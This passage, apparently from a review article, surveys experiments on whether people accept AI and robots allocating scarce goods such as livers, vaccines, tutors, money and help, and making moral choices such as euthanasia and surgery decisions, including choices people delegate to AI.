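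That experiment involved earnings, however, so it cannot show whether the two measures also diverge when lives are at stake. It also cannot separate the effect of the question from the effect of the alternatives in the five-goods experiment. To separate them, researchers would have to describe the same goods to everyone, offer some people only a human as the alternative and others the full range of methods, and ask both who should decide and how people rate the result. The goods would also have to range from those people would die without to those whose loss would be a minor disappointment, with several in between.

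People's reactions to a machine's reasons may follow a different pattern. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) compared justifications written by people with those from early language models of the GPT-3.5 family. Participants preferred the people's justifications when the stakes were low, as in scenarios with no moral conflict. In personal moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a trolley, they preferred the models' justifications, even though the models were much more utilitarian than people. One suggested reason is that people value careful deliberation when a choice is hard. A person could therefore find a robot's argument for giving Tom the dose more persuasive than a doctor's and still want the doctor to decide.

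### AI doctors and the end of life

People don't always judge an AI doctor more harshly than a human doctor when a patient's life depends on the decision, so high stakes alone don't explain distrust of machines. In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues reported eight experiments with 5,837 participants in total, mostly about patients who were unconscious or in a coma. People approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did, but there was no such difference when the doctor kept the patient on life support.

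The stakes were the same in both cases, since the patient's life depended on the decision, but the choice was different. Similarly, people rated the android lower for some boat rescues and not for others, although lives were at stake in all of them.

People still approved less of withdrawing life support even when the AI only recommended it and a human made the final decision. Having a doctor sign off on an AI's advice may therefore do little to help a hospital avoid objections to the AI, at least for this kind of decision.

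The difference also disappeared when the doctor carried out active euthanasia, for example by giving a lethal injection or by removing a respirator because the patient had demanded it. This may seem odd, because people generally find active euthanasia harder to accept than withdrawing treatment. The patient's wishes probably explain the results better than the permanence of death does, since an injection is as final as withdrawing life support. An AI that withdraws treatment from someone in a coma has to judge whether that person should go on living, which it doesn't have to do when it carries out a patient's own decision.

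Laakasuo and colleagues found two partial explanations for the lower approval of AI doctors. People thought the AI was less competent and less able to explain its decisions. The second explanation is close to the problem of understanding in the five-goods experiment, although that experiment concerned a method of sharing things out rather than a doctor's decisions. Laakasuo and colleagues also describe an earlier interview study of 30 physicians, who were unwilling to accept an AI's decisions without knowing the reasons and wanted physicians to have the last word.

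Better explanations might therefore raise approval at both high and low stakes. They would probably not remove the whole difference, since limited explainability accounts for only part of it. An explanation can also give people something to object to. Vera's brother might accept a robot's decision more easily without knowing the reason for it than after learning that the robot put Tom's odds ahead of her urgency.

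These experiments are not about allocation, because no second patient is waiting for the respirator. In a shortage, though, a decision to end treatment can also be a decision about allocation. Laakasuo and colleagues quote the developers of an algorithm that predicts which patients will die. The developers expect it to help hospitals use their resources better and to offer an additional opinion in cases of euthanasia. A hospital could act on the same prediction either because treatment can no longer help the patient or because someone else needs the machine.

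Some people might approve more readily in the second hospital, since withdrawing the respirator could save a life. But people dislike taking lifesaving resources from patients who already have them, even when no robot is involved. An AI that reassigned respirators could face both that objection and the lower approval AI doctors get for withdrawing treatment. An AI that only decided which new patient gets an unused respirator would avoid the objection and perhaps some of the drop in approval.

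A patient's own request removed the difference between human and AI doctors in the euthanasia experiment, but it can rarely settle an allocation dilemma. Vera and Tom both want the dose, so unless one gives it up, a robot that follows one patient's wishes has to go against the other's.

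## Does it matter what is being shared out?

People accept machines sharing out some goods more readily than others, but the type of good probably explains only part of the difference. How else the good could be shared out and whether people like the result seem to matter at least as much. Researchers have asked about livers, vaccines, school tutors, money and a robot's own help, and they asked people a different question each time.

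### Livers for transplant

In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) surveyed 172 people in the UK. They found that 69.2% considered it acceptable for AI to allocate donated livers, while 84.3% accepted AI in medicine generally. The survey was a pilot with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

The researchers deliberately did not ask respondents to choose between the AI and a human, because earlier studies had found that people usually prefer humans for medical and ethical decisions. They acknowledge that leaving out this comparison may have made the answers more favourable to AI. Someone who would much rather have a transplant committee decide could still call AI acceptable. Most respondents (87.2%) agreed that a committee should be able to override the AI.

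Using AI would also be a smaller change than it sounds. In the UK, livers go first to patients on a "super-urgent" list. An algorithm then ranks the other patients by how much a transplant should extend their lives, using 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

Most respondents expected AI to be more consistent than humans (89%) and less biased (82%). But 73.3% thought it less likely to consider the details of each case, and 61.6% thought it would dehumanise healthcare. The belief that AI would dehumanise healthcare was the best predictor of who found it unacceptable. Views on bias and on individual details also predicted acceptance, though less strongly. Expecting AI to be consistent did not predict acceptance, perhaps because nearly everyone expected it.

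The importance of dehumanisation is surprising, because respondents cared little about empathy in whoever allocates livers. Asked to divide 100 points among five qualities, they gave the most to accuracy, followed by impartiality, consistency, the ability to explain decisions, and empathy. Perhaps people can do without warmth in the decider but still worry about what healthcare as a whole will become if machines take over such decisions.

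The researchers also asked which facts about a patient should affect priority. They told a random half of the respondents that a transplant committee would decide and the other half that an AI would. Most people in both groups wanted the decision to take account of urgency, the chance of survival, years of life gained, age, quality of life, whether the patient would take their medication, and past and future drinking. Most thought crime, contribution to society, social disadvantage and gender were irrelevant. Answers differed very little between the two groups, although with about 86 people in each, the survey could have missed small differences.

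The liver survey asked only whether each factor should count, not which should take priority when two conflict. Most respondents would count both Vera's urgency and Tom's better odds, so their answers don't show who should get the dose. The survey therefore may not contradict Kneer and Viehoff's finding that people want an AI, more than a human, to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit, even though it seems to.

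Public opinion matters especially for organs because the public donates them. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues found that 10.5% of respondents said they would be less likely to donate if AI allocated livers, while 72.7% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The researchers note that a real 10% fall in donations would be serious. They didn't ask whether these respondents would otherwise have donated, so the true loss could be smaller.

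### Vaccines for teachers or prisoners

Lünich and Kieslich (2022), in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy*, ran a survey experiment with 1,602 people in Germany in March and April 2021, when the general public could not yet get a COVID-19 vaccine. Each person read that either a computer system or Germany's standing commission on vaccination, a human panel, had decided whom to vaccinate first. The decision favoured teachers in some versions and prisoners in others.

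Earlier in the survey, respondents had rated how they would feel about giving each group priority. On a scale from 1 to 5, teachers averaged 4.31 and prisoners 2.09. After reading the decision, respondents rated its legitimacy on the same scale, using statements such as "I accept the decision". Decisions that put teachers first scored about 3.34, and those that put prisoners first scored 0.66 points lower.

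Who made the decision hardly affected the scores. When teachers were put first, the estimated score was 3.39 for the commission and 3.36 for the computer system. Lünich and Kieslich conclude that "it does not matter who decides" in this case, but they did not test that difference directly. They mainly wanted to know whether people who trusted the decider would be more willing to accept a result they disliked. Trust made no such difference for either decider. People who trusted the decider more did not even rate its decisions as more legitimate overall.

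People who trusted AI in general were much more likely to think that computer systems were a good way to distribute vaccines, though respondents on average were undecided (mean 2.88). So trust can affect whether people want a machine to distribute vaccines without affecting whether they accept its decisions.

People were also fairly willing to accept a result they disliked. Their liking for the two groups differed by 2.22 points, more than three times the difference in legitimacy. Many must have disliked vaccinating prisoners first but still been willing to accept it.

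The result might have been different with another human decider. The commission already advised on who should be vaccinated first, and people trusted it only slightly more than the computer system (2.93 and 2.77). The computer system might have compared worse with a doctor known for integrity, or better with a politician known for favouring friends.

Real vaccine algorithms have also been criticised for their results. In December 2020, an algorithm at Stanford's medical centre gave priority to older staff and ignored exposure to COVID-19 patients. Only a few frontline doctors were among the first to be offered the vaccine, and the doctors protested.

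In the German state of Bavaria, an algorithm gave appointments first to people with higher scores. For people aged 80 or over, the score was their age, while younger people in the priority group, such as medical staff, received a random score between 80 and 100. Almost all of the younger people therefore outranked 80-year-olds, few of whom got an appointment. People would probably have made the same complaints about a clerk who followed the same rule.

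### Tutors for struggling students

Parents in the United States rated an algorithm as fairer than each of four common ways of allocating school tutors, but how much fairer depended heavily on the alternative. For *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample in November 2021, and their main results cover 4,378 parents.

The parents read about a school district that could not afford a tutor for every student who had fallen behind during the pandemic. The district already had a way of choosing students but was considering an algorithm that predicted who would have to repeat ninth grade. The researchers randomly varied the existing method, and parents said whether it or the algorithm was fairer.

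| Existing method | Parents who thought the algorithm was fairer |
|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | 81% |
| Simple rule based on test scores and family income | 61% |
| Counsellors' judgement or parents' requests | 54% to 56% |

Every method took into account the family's financial need and the student's performance. Most parents did not feel strongly about which method was fairer. The average ratings ranged from 3.07 to 3.57 on a scale where 1 meant the existing method was definitely fairer and 5 meant the algorithm was.

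The parents also explained their answers. Johnson and Zhang coded 422 explanations themselves and used a language model to code the rest. Nearly all parents who mentioned targeting wanted the tutors to go to the students who needed them most, which explains why the lottery did so badly. One parent wrote that a lottery "may miss a student that really needs it".

Parents disagreed about how to identify the students who need help. Those who preferred the algorithm liked that it was impersonal, and some pointed out that the students who most need help may not have parents who ask for it. Those who preferred counsellors or parents' requests thought that people who know a child can notice things that are missing from the data.

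These views varied more with education and politics than with race. Among parents with a college degree, 70% thought the algorithm was fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40% of those with no education beyond high school. The figures were 62% for liberals and 32% for conservatives. Earlier research had found that schools respond more to advantaged families, so Johnson and Zhang had expected less educated parents to distrust parents' requests. Those parents instead favoured requests over the algorithm.

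The researchers then told everyone about a flaw in the algorithm. It had no earlier grades or test scores for students who had moved from other districts, many of whom came from poorer families, so it wrongly rated these students as low need. Before reading this, 63% of parents had called the algorithm fairer. Afterwards, 43% said the district should use it.

Some of the fall may not reflect changed minds, because the second question asked which method the district should use rather than which was fairer. Parents also learned about a bias in the algorithm but not about any bias in the other methods. Among parents who had first called the algorithm fairer, those with a high school education or less were about 10 percentage points more likely to turn against it than those with a college degree. Those with incomes under $30,000 were about 8 points more likely to do so than those with incomes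 over $100,000. Parents seem to have objected more when the flaw was more likely to affect families like theirs.

The algorithm did much better here than in the five-goods experiment, where it ranked near the bottom of five methods. One possible reason is that Johnson and Zhang told parents what the algorithm would predict and what information it would use, so it was easier to understand. They also compared the algorithm with one alternative at a time and asked a yes-or-no question about fairness.

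### Money that people had earned

In *Ruled by robots*, people voted on who would redistribute their own earnings, whereas participants in the experiments so far judged a choice that did not affect them directly. The voters, nearly all students at a German university, earned tokens from a coin toss, from counting zeros in a grid and from a reasoning puzzle. These stood for luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired the students, showed them what each had earned, and asked whether a human or an algorithm should decide how to share the tokens between them.

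The researchers told the human, an anonymous person with nothing to gain, to "make a fair decision". The algorithm used the answers of 506 people in the UK and Germany about what a fair division would be. The algorithm got about 64% of the votes. The 192 voters each voted six times, with different partners, so the votes are not independent. But even if everyone had voted the same way all six times, 64% of 192 people would still be clearly above half.

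The researchers had expected people to choose the algorithm mainly to avoid favouritism. At the start, everyone picked one of two paintings, and in some sessions the players and the human decider could see one another's picks. This gave the human a trivial reason to favour a player who had picked the same painting. Showing the picks made no difference to the votes, although people in these sessions rated the decisions about a third of a point lower. Players who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were somewhat more likely to vote for the human.

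After learning the results, the players used seven-point scales to rate how fair each decision was and how happy they were with it. The table shows how much three features changed the ratings, after the researchers accounted for the others.

| Feature of the decision | Change in satisfaction | Change in fairness rating |
|---|---|---|
| A human made it | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| The player lost tokens overall | -0.52 | -0.90 |
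| It followed no consistent principle | -0.78 | -1.38 |

The human had this small advantage despite losing the vote, and getting the decider they had voted for did not raise players' ratings.

Losing tokens mattered much more than who decided. The 2022 working paper version of *Ruled by robots* gives further evidence of self-interest. Players first rated the decisions without knowing how much each kind of token was worth, then rated one of the decisions again after finding out. The more money a player turned out to have earned, the more their ratings rose, even their fairness ratings.

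But players cared even more about whether a decision followed some principle than about their own interests, and they did not have to share the principle. Someone who thought people should keep what they earn through effort did not rate an equal split as less fair. Players objected when a decision mixed principles, for example by splitting the tokens earned through effort but not the winnings from the coin toss.

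The algorithm made this mistake in 13% of its decisions, compared with 3% for the humans, because of how it used the survey. When one player had earned 100 tokens by counting zeros and the other had earned none, about 76% of the people surveyed would have left the tokens alone and 22% would have split them equally. The algorithm picked each option at random, with a probability matching its share of the survey answers. It made a separate draw for each kind of token, so it could follow one principle for effort and another for luck.

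Choosing at random also lowered the algorithm's agreement with people. It would match about 63% of the people surveyed on average (0.76² + 0.22²), compared with 76% if it always left the tokens alone.

The researchers suggest that a more consistent algorithm could overcome the lower ratings. It would probably help, but the human's advantage of about a quarter of a point remained after they accounted for inconsistency. The vote is also limited because the players were choosing between one unknown person and a system based on the views of hundreds. Some may have been voting for the combined judgment of many people rather than for a machine.

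### A robot's own help

Sometimes the scarce good is the robot's time. A robot that carries supplies for two nurses can help only one at a time, and the nurses can watch how it divides its help over a whole shift. In *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot*, Claure, Narcomey and colleagues studied this with a version of Space Invaders, an arcade game in which players shoot at alien ships. They presented two studies in March 2026.

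The first study used the same kind of game as the team's earlier work. Each of 40 people competed against one robot while another, Nao, helped both sides. In one round Nao divided its help equally. In the other two it favoured one side, either in the first minute or in the second. The participants then watched a recording of each round and rated the fairness of Nao's help from 1 to 5 at three points.

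| Nao's help | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal in the first minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 |
| Unequal in the second minute | 2.82 | 3.25 | 1.82 |

When Nao always helped equally, its ratings stayed steady and averaged 3.35. Unequal help lowered them sharply, and a minute of equal help afterwards did not clearly restore them. This may be because Nao stopped favouring one side but did not make up for what the other side had missed. In the drinks experiment by Gates and her co-authors, people wanted a second round to compensate for the first, so a robot that compensated the neglected side might recover more of its reputation.

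Participants gave similar ratings whether Nao favoured them or their rival. This appears to contradict the money experiment, where losing tokens lowered the ratings. But 40 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The rival was also a robot, and people may feel little guilt about beating a machine or little resentment when one gets more help.

The second study replaced the robot rival with another person. In each of 36 pairs, both players could win a $2 bonus by reaching a target score, so one player's success did not prevent the other's. The helping robot followed one of four policies, which it announced in advance. Under the two unbiased policies, it either switched between players every 15 seconds or helped whoever was at least 50 points behind. Under the other two, it spent 50 seconds of every minute helping a particular player.

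Players rated the biased policies at 2.87 on average and the unbiased ones at 3.71. The gap was widest at the end, when they knew who had won the bonus. Ratings also depended on what players had expected. Among those who had expected an unbiased robot, the final ratings averaged 2.11 if it was biased and 3.85 if it was not. Among those who had expected bias, the averages were 2.66 and 3.43, a difference that could be due to chance.

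The main analysis combined the players who benefited from a biased policy with those who lost out, so it can't show how much self-interest affected their ratings. It also treated equal help and help for the weaker player as one category, although a player who is ahead gets half the help under the first policy and none under the second.

Both studies measured fairness rather than trust. Claure and colleagues mention earlier research in which people tended to trust a robot less after experiencing its biased behaviour, but the two games don't show whether trust would fall or recover in the same way. Neither game had a human helper, so they don't show whether people would have been more forgiving of a person.

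### The good, the alternative or the outcome?

These studies can't simply be ranked by how well the machine did, because they differ in more than the good.

| Good | Alternative to the machine | What people had at stake | How the machine did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livers | None | Nothing immediate | 69.2% found it acceptable |
| Vaccines | Expert commission | Perhaps their place in the queue | Its decisions seemed about as legitimate |
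| Tutors | One of four methods | Nothing immediate | 54% to 81% thought it fairer |
| Money | One anonymous person | Their own earnings | It won about 64% of votes but got slightly lower ratings |
| A robot's help | None | A bonus of a dollar or two | It got higher ratings when it was unbiased |

Comparisons within a single study are more useful. The liver survey asked the same people about using AI in medicine, in allocating medical resources generally, and in allocating livers. On a scale from 1 (perfectly acceptable) to 7 (totally unacceptable), the averages were 2.55, 2.99 and 3.26. People were 0.44 points warier of AI allocating scarce medical resources than of AI in medicine generally, and another 0.27 points warier when the resource was livers. This is some evidence that the good matters, though the effect is small. The five-goods experiment also found that people's view of the algorithm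 depended on the good.

Support for an algorithm can depend heavily on what it is compared with, even when the good being shared out stays the same. Just over half of parents thought the algorithm was fairer than a counsellor or parents' requests, but 81% thought it was fairer than a lottery. A company could therefore report much more public support for its hospital robot by comparing it with a lottery instead of a doctor. Different alternatives could also explain why a machine seems more acceptable for one good than another.

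The outcome also had a larger effect than the decider in the two experiments that measured both. In the vaccine experiment, putting prisoners first lowered legitimacy by 0.66 points, while replacing the commission with a computer changed it by about 0.03. In the money experiment, losing tokens lowered the fairness rating by 0.90 points, nearly four times the effect of having an algorithm decide. Only the money result clearly reflects self-interest. Most Germans who objected to putting prisoners first probably did so because of who they thought deserved the vaccine, rather than to protect their own place in the queue.

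People also don't always prefer the method that serves them best. Less educated parents liked decisions based on parents' requests, although schools tend to listen more to advantaged parents. The less educated parents may not have known this, or may have cared more about having a say. When they learned of a flaw in the algorithm that could harm families like theirs, they were more likely than others to reject it. Their interests may therefore affect their views mainly when someone points out how a method could affect them.

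None of these studies was designed to survey patients who had just lost a scarce treatment to someone else. Tom might well call the robot's choice fair, and Vera might object just as strongly if a doctor had made it. Surveying only the patients who received a dose, or only those who did not, could change a hospital's approval figures more than replacing the doctor with a robot would.

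## Are people willing to let machines make these choices?

Most people say a human should make life-and-death choices, even when they know the machine's choice turned out well. Many change their minds if the machine makes fewer mistakes or the human may be biased. In two experiments on donations, people facing a moral choice handed it to an AI system more often than to another person, though most made it themselves.

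### Driving, parole, surgery and war

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, reported nine studies with people in the United States and Canada. In most of them, each participant read about either a human or a machine that had to make a serious decision. Participants then rated how much they agreed that it was appropriate for this decider to make such decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. The researchers reversed the third rating and averaged all three, so 5 means full acceptance and 1 means full rejection.

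| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

In the surgery stories, a boy hit by a car would probably never walk again without an operation, which had a 5% chance of killing him. In the military story, an officer or a computer system fired a missile at a suspected terrorist and missed him.

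These gaps are much larger than those in the boat rescues. The android's penalty for saving the drunk fisherman had a *d* of about 0.25, while the gaps in this table have *d*s from about 0.6 to 1.6. One likely reason is that participants in the boat studies were asked about a decision, whereas Bigman and Gray asked theirs whether the decider should make such decisions at all.

People rated both human and machine deciders higher when the outcome was good, but they still preferred the humans. In a study of 485 people, participants found a missile strike more acceptable when it killed the terrorist and only slightly hurt some bystanders than when it killed children, but they still preferred the officer to the computer by a wide margin. The machine that cured the boy scored 2.71, slightly below the doctor whose patient died. The two scores come from separate studies with somewhat different wording,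 so the comparison is rough.

None of these cases is an allocation dilemma, since nobody else was waiting for the boy's operation. The studies also covered only decisions with a moral side, so people might object just as much to machines making other kinds of decisions, as Bigman and Gray acknowledge.

### What people think machines lack

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people think moral decisions require a full mind and that machines don't have one. They divide the mind into agency (the ability to think, plan and communicate) and experience (the ability to feel things such as pain, fear and compassion). In the parole study, people rated the human committee 3.88 out of 5 for agency and 3.70 for experience, and the computer 2.73 and 1.20.

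The researchers then estimated how much of the gap in acceptance these ratings could account for. The ratings accounted for about 60% of it in the parole study. In the studies where the boy died or the missile killed children, the ratings for agency and experience together accounted for nearly all of the gap. When the boy recovered, only agency clearly mattered.

This kind of analysis can't prove that the perceived lack of a mind causes the objection, because someone who dislikes the machine for another reason may also give it low ratings for thinking and feeling. A better test is to change how much the machine seems to feel. Bigman and Gray had 240 people listen to a recording of the surgery computer. Half heard a flat voice say it had no emotions, and half heard an expressive voice say it could feel them. The expressive voice raised ratings of the computer's ability to feel from 1.14 to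 1.95, but acceptance rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, an increase that could be due to chance.

Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings may also unsettle people, which would cancel out the benefit. But a score of 1.95 is still low, so the study compared a machine that seemed to feel nothing with one that seemed to feel very little.

Another explanation is that people expect a machine to overlook whatever is unusual about their case. In earlier medical research by Longoni and colleagues, people who saw themselves as different from others were more reluctant to accept a computer's assessment. They were less reluctant when the assessment was for an average person. Most respondents in the liver survey also expected AI to pay less attention to individual details.

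*Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, 2024) examined which qualities matter most in an allocation problem by asking people in the UK about waiting lists for non-emergency treatment such as physiotherapy. In one study, 300 people each judged 40 imaginary centres that decided which patients to see first. One group judged centres run by human staff, and the other judged centres run by a computer program. Each centre had between one and five stars for each of four qualities, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it was for the centre to make these decisions.

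| Quality | Effect of one extra star on the rating |
|---|---|
| Making no errors | +0.40 |
| Making decisions without bias | +0.31 |
| Flexible thinking and good communication | +0.22 |
| Compassion | +0.14 |

The order was the same for human staff and the program, so feeling seems to matter less here than Bigman and Gray's explanation suggests. This may be because a physiotherapy list is less emotional than a decision about a dying child. But respondents to the liver survey also gave empathy the least weight, even though getting a liver can be a matter of life and death.

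### When the machine does better

When both had equal stars, participants in the waiting-list study rated human staff as more appropriate (2.89) than the program (2.58). One extra star for avoiding errors more than closed this gap, as a program with four stars for avoiding errors and three for everything else scored 3.00, slightly more than human staff with three stars throughout. A program with five stars for compassion still scored lower than the staff.

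In a further study, Rolison and colleagues had 153 people compare the program with human staff on a scale from -3 (strongly favouring the staff) to +3 (strongly favouring the program). The average was -0.24 when the two performed equally well, +0.33 when the program was better at avoiding errors but otherwise equal, and +0.89 when it was much better. People also favoured the program on average when it was better at avoiding bias or at thinking flexibly.

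Bigman and Gray found a much bigger reversal when they asked 201 people whether a doctor or a machine should decide on the boy's surgery. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the machine, compared with 72% when the machine's rate was 95%.

The machine's higher success rate made little difference when people could not choose between deciders. In another version, 409 people each rated a single decider after learning that doctors on average succeed 75% of the time. The machine was no more acceptable with a 95% success rate than with 75%. Even at 95%, it scored slightly below an average doctor (2.63 versus 2.94), though that gap could be due to chance. A hospital might therefore change few minds by advertising its robot's success rate, but many patients might pick the robot if the hospital let them choose between it and a doctor.

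Success is also harder to define in the case of Vera and Tom. People agree that the boy should walk again and that a waiting list should have no clerical errors. But a robot that always treats the patient with the best odds could have an excellent survival rate, and anyone who thinks urgency should come first would still think it made the wrong choices. Better performance can win people over only if they agree on what the machine should achieve.

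Many people would accept a machine's help as long as a human makes the final decision. When Bigman and Gray offered 100 people three ways to decide about the surgery, 64 chose a doctor with a recommendation from the machine, 32 chose a doctor alone, and 4 chose the machine alone.

### When the human may be biased

People can think a machine is more impartial than a human and still want the human to decide. Researchers in Ireland, Canada and New Zealand found this in 2022, in the first of three online experiments. About 120 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where a manager chose whom to hire and one where an AI system did. On a scale from -10 (the manager is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial), their average rating was +4.2, but 77% wanted the manager to decide.

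Some participants may have wanted a decision-maker they could influence, which is not really a moral objection to machines. On average, participants thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job, and one complained that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm".

In the second experiment, 369 people considered jobs, layoffs, university places and loans. They chose between an AI system that looked only at merit and a human who favoured people with certain characteristics. The share who chose the AI depended on whom the human favoured:

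| The human's bias | Chose the AI |
|---|---|
| Would help the participant | 37% |
| Might help or hurt | 63% |
| Would hurt the participant | 81% |

Self-interest explains much of this pattern, but more than a third of the people who would have benefited from the bias still chose the AI.

The researchers had made the human plainly prejudiced, which made the AI easier to prefer. The third experiment was subtler, asking 318 people to imagine being a shop manager whom others in the trade either respected or looked down on, and to choose who would interview them for a new job. Among those told to imagine high status, 19% chose an AI interviewer, compared with 41% of those told to imagine low status. Fear of prejudice more than doubled support for the AI, but most people still preferred the human.

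These experiments were about applicants rather than patients, but similar motives could arise on a hospital ward. Vera's brother wants the robot to choose because the doctor plays golf with Tom, and Tom may want the doctor to choose for the same reason.

### Checking the rules or making the decision

People may also find AI more acceptable when it enforces rules that humans have made. On Vera and Tom's ward, for example, an AI could check whether the staff had followed the hospital's written rule, without choosing the patient. In March 2026, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues reported five studies of this role in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*

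Their stories were about companies. In the first study, either an AI system or an executive made sure that a shoe manufacturer kept to ethical standards. The 259 people in the analysis were more willing to buy the shoes if the AI did the checking (4.88 out of 7, compared with 4.53). The researchers found similar gaps among 396 Australian students who read about milk or T-shirts. In a study of 299 people about a bank, overall evaluations favored the AI by a wider margin (5.24, compared with 4.21). Participants also suspected the AI of ulterior motives much less than they suspected the human.

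The researchers think this difference in suspicion explains the AI's advantage. To test this, they told some participants in a fourth study that the checker, whether AI or human, had previously put profit ahead of ethics. That should have removed the advantage, but the AI led by 0.32 points without this information and by 0.30 points with it. People who read it still suspected the human more. Because the test didn't make people equally suspicious of both, the explanation remains plausible but unproven.

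In the fifth study, 302 Americans considered either an AI that would check a clothing company's compliance with existing labour standards or one that would decide what the standards should be. They used a slider from 0 (a human) to 100 (an AI) to show which would lead to more ethical outcomes in that role. The average was 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding.

So people were clearly more open to AI as a checker, but even then they did not prefer it to a human. One possible reason is that the human was now a better alternative. The earlier stories mentioned executives whose pay depended on profit, while this one left them out and named the human Everett. The questions also differed, since the first studies mostly asked about buying products and this one asked about ethics.

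Rolison and colleagues found no such difference between following rules and making them. In their last study, they told half of 310 people that the waiting-list centres had to follow strict rules and the other half that the centres made their own. Both groups preferred human staff to the program by about the same amount. Perhaps the role mattered less because participants saw how well the program performed and did not have to guess this from its role.

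### Handing over a real decision

Studies of what people say about machines can't show what they would do when given a choice. In *Rage against the machine*, an early experiment on such choices, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found that people hesitated to delegate a task to a machine when the result affected someone else. Impartial observers were also fairly critical of people who delegated. Neither trust in the machine nor its perceived usefulness explained the pattern, so the researchers concluded that people dislike the very use of machines in moral matters.

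In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether delegating to a machine protects people from punishment. In 2019, they gave 149 people at a German university five minutes to solve ten picture puzzles. Each person then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another person in one group and an algorithm in the other. The researchers gave the algorithm the same error rate as the people in the room and showed participants how often their possible delegate made mistakes.

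Participants whose pay depended on the decision could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. The table shows the average adjustment after a failure.

| Available delegate | Decision-maker used own answers | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| Algorithm | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

On average, people gave a small reward even after a failure, so "avoiding punishment" meant receiving about 44 cents more for a failure by the algorithm than for one's own failure. A difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The 10-cent difference for human delegates could easily be due to chance. However, the researchers tested the two groups separately, and a clear effect in only one does not prove that the groups differ, so this is weak evidence that machines make good scapegoats.

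Participants did not clearly take advantage of this leniency. The share who delegated was 56% when the delegate was the algorithm and 46% when it was a person, a difference that could be due to chance. They seem to have delegated mainly because they doubted their own answers.

The puzzles had right answers, which moral dilemmas often lack. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) used a real allocation dilemma. Participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net, which would protect one child from malaria, and a $7 donation for vitamin A for seven children. If a participant did nothing, the money went to the net. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

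Participants could also delegate the choice, but then they would never learn what happened. Some could delegate only to another participant, and the researchers would copy the choice that person had made. Others could delegate only to an AI system, and the researchers told them nothing about how it worked or how good it was.

In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. In the second, with about 4,800 members of the German and American public, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the other person. Both gaps are about ten percentage points, like the one in the puzzle experiment. Feier and colleagues may have found the same effect but had too few participants to confirm it.

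In the second experiment, half the participants made the choice only hypothetically:

| Available delegate | Delegated a real choice | Delegated a hypothetical choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Another person | 15.9% | 20.7% |

When the donation was real, people became more willing to delegate to the AI and less willing to delegate to a person. A survey with only hypothetical choices would have missed more than half of the gap in willingness between the two.

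### Passing on the responsibility

Hüholt and Szech think that people delegate partly to escape responsibility, and that delegating to an AI is easier to justify than delegating to a stranger. People would struggle to explain why a stranger's moral choice would be better than their own, but an AI might have abilities that nobody in the experiment could check.

People's ratings of AI's moral abilities partly support this idea. Participants who could delegate a real donation to the AI rated its abilities at 2.81 out of 5 on average, and those with a hypothetical donation rated them at 2.63. Participants who could delegate only to a person gave AI an average rating of 2.47, whether the donation was real or hypothetical. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the offer of an AI delegate must have raised the ratings.

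However, it may have done so because people saw an AI that the researchers trusted with a real donation as more capable, rather than because it gave them an excuse. The effect is also small, and every average was below the midpoint of the scale.

The reasons people gave in the first experiment are harder to interpret. Of the 68 people who delegated to the AI, 30 said it would make a better decision. Only one of the 27 who delegated to a person gave that reason. Almost equal numbers said they wanted to hand over responsibility, 13 of those who delegated to the AI and 12 of those who delegated to a person. Taken at face value, this means that more people delegated to the AI because they thought it would choose better, not because they wanted to avoid responsibility. Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief was itself a convenient excuse, since participants knew nothing about how the AI worked.

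In the second experiment, people who delegated the choice reported feeling less responsible than those who made it themselves, and the difference was larger when they delegated to the AI. People who felt less responsible from the start may have been more likely to delegate, so this does not show that delegating reduced their sense of responsibility.

### A moral objection or a matter of alternatives?

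Gogoll and Uhl's conclusion implies that people have a stable moral objection to machines making such choices. Alternatively, people's answers may depend on who would decide if the machine didn't, and on whether they could pass on a burden of their own.

Some people seem to object firmly to machines making these choices. When Bigman and Gray asked people to choose between a doctor and a machine, 28% still preferred the doctor when the doctor's decisions would turn out badly 25 times in 100 and the machine's only 5 times. But 7% chose the machine when the two were equally good and 72% chose it when it was better, so roughly 65% of people would switch if it performed well enough. These shares are approximate because each group had only about 100 people.

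For this larger group, the second reading fits better. A stable objection can't easily explain why people preferred AI to a biased human, or why most players in the redistribution vote chose an algorithm over a stranger. If the objection were stable, people should also be more reluctant to delegate to an AI when the decision is real, but Hüholt and Szech found the opposite.

The two studies that found the clearest objection date from 2018, before most people had used a chatbot, so changing attitudes may explain part of the difference in results. But Feier and colleagues found no reluctance in 2019, so experience with chatbots can't be the whole explanation.

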